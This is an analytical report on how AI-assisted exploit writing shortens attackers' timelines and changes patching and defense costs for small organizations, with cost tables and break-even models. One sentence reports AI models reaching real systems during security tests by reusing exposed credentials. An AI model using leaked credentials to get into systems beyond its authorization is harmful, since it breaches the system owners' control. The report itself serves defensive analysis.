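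An average of −7 days is compatible with CISA's median of 2 to 5 days, because a few long-lived zero-days can make the mean negative even when most attacks follow the patch. For example, if attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the median is 5 days but the mean is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10, or −7 days.

Garrity's median is far longer, at 80 days, because it includes flaws of any age. It fell from 120 days in 2025, mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the total, 30% instead of 36%. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) implies that the share of flaws attackers had used within 31 days of publication barely changed, from about 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026.

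The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of exploited flaws of high or critical severity doubled in 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Time from patch to first attack | 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Exploited flaws of high or critical severity | 2025 | 146, up from 71 |
| Garrity | Time from publication to first known attack, flaws of any age | January to June 2026 | Median of 80 days, down from 120 |
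| Lbath and colleagues | Time from publication to CISA's listing, if under 90 days | 2022 to mid-July 2026 | Median of 2 to 5 days, no trend |
| Martin, on the NCSC | AI-assisted attacks | September to November 2026 | "Marked rise" |
| Nippon.com | Breach reports in Japan | 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 |

Both studies that found no acceleration stop before September, so they cannot contradict the reports of a rise since then. They also count exploited flaws, while the Japanese regulator counts breaches. If attackers used the same 200 flaws against ten times as many organizations, the number of exploited flaws would not change. Catalogues also miss some attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

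### A fix can show attackers the flaw

A published patch shows where the flaw was. Anyone who compares OpenBSD's code before and after its patch, for example, sees which check the unpatched machines lack and then only has to work out which values cause harm. PentesterLab (2026) explains that defenders used to have some time after a patch because an attacker had to notice which change mattered for security, understand why, reconstruct the flaw and write an exploit.

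AI can now turn patches into working exploits quickly. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the customary 90-day period for repairs assumes that nobody else will soon find the same flaw and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Lbath and colleagues cite tests in which Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out.

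Even a rumor of a flaw can be enough for attackers to find it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a patch for discussion in August 2026. Willison (2026) quotes his account that a website began receiving probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, adds that Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. This is one maintainer's experience, but it fits the case of a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

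Suppose an organization installs a patch after 43 days. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit from the patch, the organization is exposed for 23 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 42. Cutting the attackers' time from a day to an hour adds less than a day of exposure. Once attackers can write an exploit in about a day, the length of exposure therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the organization installs the patch.

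### How long organizations take to install fixes

The 43 days in this example comes from real data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that this was the median time organizations took to fully fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue, up from 32 days a year earlier. The data run from October 2024 to November 2025. According to Garrity, CISA now recommends a limit of as little as three days for the most dangerous of these flaws.

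Organizations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, but they had about 50% more flaws to fix. At those rates, an organization that fixed 38 of 100 flaws in 2024 would have fixed 39 of 150 in 2025. This rough calculation suggests that organizations repaired about as many flaws as before but had no spare capacity for the increase.

Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a large company's machines. The evidence on small organizations is mostly about their update policies. A UK government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that only 32% of British businesses had a rule to install security updates within two weeks. A business without such a rule may still update promptly if its software does so automatically.

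Automatic updates help less than one might expect. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, patches reached half of the machines in 27 days when the software updated itself silently, and in 41 days when users had to update it by hand. Many computers are switched off, or run a program for weeks without the restart that an update needs. If an attacker can write an exploit in a day, half of the machines stay exposed for almost a month even with silent updates.

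### The trailing-edge argument

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that neglecting security had been a fairly reasonable gamble for "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow updates. Skilled attackers were scarcer than vulnerable companies, because many people with the right skills preferred well-paid legal jobs and others feared arrest. Attackers therefore ignored most small firms. Firms were also rarely liable for the harm that a breach would do to their customers, so they had little reason to pay for it.

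The paper predicted that cheaper attacks would make more small firms worth attacking, and that with faster exploit writing, even today's best defenders would update too slowly. Verizon's finding that 69% of ransomware victims do not pay helps illustrate the first prediction. If a small firm has a 31% chance of paying a $5,000 ransom, a successful break-in is worth $1,550 on average. If each attempt takes $1,000 of skilled labor, the attacker needs a success rate of 65% to break even. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report of AI agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. If that is the cost per attempt, a success rate of 1.6% is enough.

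Lower costs could also bring back attackers that better defenses had driven out. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, describes an analysis by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, who found that defenders had been doing better than most people thought. Defenders had made attacks more expensive, which left "perhaps fewer but fiercer predators".

The autumn records support the prediction of more attacks. The NCSC's account, the campaign against retailers and the Japanese figures all fit it, although none of them compares trailing-edge organizations with others. Garrity's finding is weaker support. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, a larger share than in earlier years, and many of those were in plugins for WordPress, which many small organizations use for their sites. But security companies have catalogued far more WordPress flaws since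 2024, so better recording may explain part of the increase.

The second change is less evident so far. The share of flaws that attackers use within a month of publication has hardly moved. About 30% of the flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026 had been public for over a year, and an organization that installs available fixes within a year would usually have been safe from those. This matches the NCSC's report that attackers are using familiar weaknesses. For now, the organizations slowest to install fixes seem to be in more danger from cheap attacks on old flaws than from secret flaws that only AI can find. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations in this position.

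### What others pay for

An organization with little money doesn't have to search most of the software it uses for vulnerabilities. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla search their own products and send the fixes to every customer. According to Lbath and colleagues, companies and projects published 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software from January to October 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Third parties, such as independent researchers, published 1.6 times as many. Code owners seem to have gained the most from AI discovery so far, and their customers share the benefit if they install the updates.

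Large companies also pay for scans of open-source code through programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak, but maintainers have not kept up with the reports. A small organization receives the fixes only if its suppliers include them in their products. Tools that automatically update open-source components make this more likely. In one study, projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates, and only 3% of the updates broke the program.

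Hosted services go further, because the provider installs the fixes. A charity that moves its email to a large provider no longer needs someone to patch a mail server, but a breach of the provider can now affect the charity too. Verizon found that a third party played a part in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software provider, steal the digital keys that connect it to its customers, and use them to take the customers' data. A large provider can afford better security than the charity, but one mistake can expose thousands of customers.

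Access to strong models is more limited. Glasswing is open only to selected partners, and governments and banks have been asking to join, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. A reader's comment under Schneier's post about OCaml quotes Madhavapeddy as saying his team "could use access now". Most small organizations write little software that they could repair before open-weight models catch up, so they would benefit more if their suppliers got early access than if they got it themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a service that searches for flaws in open-source projects whose maintainers opt in.

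A small organization with a strong model still can't use it as freely as an attacker can. Martin reports that an NCSC official made this point about defenders in general in September. One likely reason is that a defender's mistakes do more harm. If a defender's agent makes a bad change to a clinic's network, the clinic may have to cancel appointments, whereas an attacker whose agent fails usually loses only the money spent on the attempt.

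### What an organization pays for alone

If only one organization uses a program, nobody else will search it for flaws. Suppose 10,000 organizations use the same open-source library, and one of them, a clinic, also has its own booking program. A search of the library costs $20,000, about as much as the OpenBSD search, and finds 40 flaws. A search of the smaller booking program costs $2,000 and finds eight. Each repair takes an engineer two days at $1,000 a day.

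| | Shared library | Clinic's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Repairs | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost per organization | $10 | $18,000 |
| Cost per organization after ten times as much searching | $32 | $44,000 |

The last row assumes that ten times as much searching finds 50% more flaws. The clinic's share of the library's cost remains trivial, while its own program becomes much more expensive. The clinic may pay nothing for the library because a large company pays for it. But an hour of an employee's time spent installing the update by hand costs more than the clinic's $10 share of finding and fixing the flaws.

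If flaws in the booking program would cost the clinic $10,000 on average, Gordon and Loeb's bound suggests spending at most about $3,700 to protect it. Even the smaller search with repairs costs almost five times that. The clinic would probably do better to replace the program with a hosted service or make it unreachable from the internet.

Popular software also attracts more spending by attackers, which could cancel the advantage of sharing the cost of defense. If an attacker could rob all 10,000 users of a program with one flaw, the flaw would be worth 10,000 times as much as one in a program with a single user. Defenders who had to match the attacker's spending would then pay as much per user as the owner of the single-user program. But an attacker who uses a flaw widely risks discovery. If the software's maker notices and delivers a fix after 500 break-ins, the flaw is worth only 500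 times as much, and each user's share of the cost falls to a twentieth. Fast automatic updates therefore reduce the cost of shared defense as well as the number of break-ins.

Each organization must also manage its own passwords and settings, even on hosted services. Verizon found that third-party organizations took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on their cloud accounts. Only 23% had added a second login check, such as a code from a phone, to every account that lacked one. AI agents can exploit these mistakes without finding a software flaw. Martin reports that models from four large companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

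Old devices are another private cost. Firewalls, routers and remote-access devices connect directly to the internet, and their makers eventually stop supplying fixes. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) quotes Verizon on opportunistic attacks against small businesses, in which 38% of victims had credentials stolen and 29% had unpatched flaws in such devices. Using AI to find more flaws cannot protect a device that no longer receives patches. The organization has to replace or disconnect it, and that expense does not depend on how much attackers spend on finding flaws.

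### Attackers who want any victim and attackers who want one

A criminal who attacks thousands of organizations looks for victims that are cheap to attack. If breaking into a small firm is worth $1,550 to the criminal on average, an attempt with a 5% chance of success brings in about $78 on average and costs $25. If automatic updates and a second login check cut that chance to 0.5%, the attempt brings in only about $8, and the criminal loses money. The firm is then safe from this kind of criminal, however rich, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

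The firm can lose this protection as attacks get cheaper. At $2.50 an attempt, it is worth attacking again, and it would have to push the success rate below about 0.16% to make attacks unprofitable. Being better protected than other firms also helps less than it used to. When attackers were short of skilled labor, they could attack only some of the vulnerable firms and preferred the easiest. An attacker with cheap agents can try every firm that offers an expected profit.

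An attacker who wants one particular victim doesn't move on to an easier one. Such attackers are rare in the records of breaches at small businesses. Verizon classed the motive as financial in 100% of those breaches and 99% of breaches at healthcare organizations. But espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration and 71% at utilities. A small town's water supplier, with its small budget, may therefore face a foreign government. The records may miss some cases, because spies try to stay hidden. Kutscher reports a median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion, and nearly 400 days for intrusions with one particular tool. Many organizations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by then they can no longer see how the intruder got in.

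Against a rich attacker, the supplier still benefits from what Apple or Google spends on the devices and browsers it uses, but its own software has no such support. Suppose the supplier spends $2,000 searching a custom control program for flaws, and a government spends $1 million. Under the logarithmic formula, with the illustrative b = 0.75, the government can expect to find about 6.7 flaws that the supplier missed. A few more scans would not close that gap, but the supplier can disconnect the program from the internet, keep a manual way to run the pumps, and store less information that a foreign government would want. These measures also cost money, but the amount depends on the size of the waterworks, not on the government's search budget.
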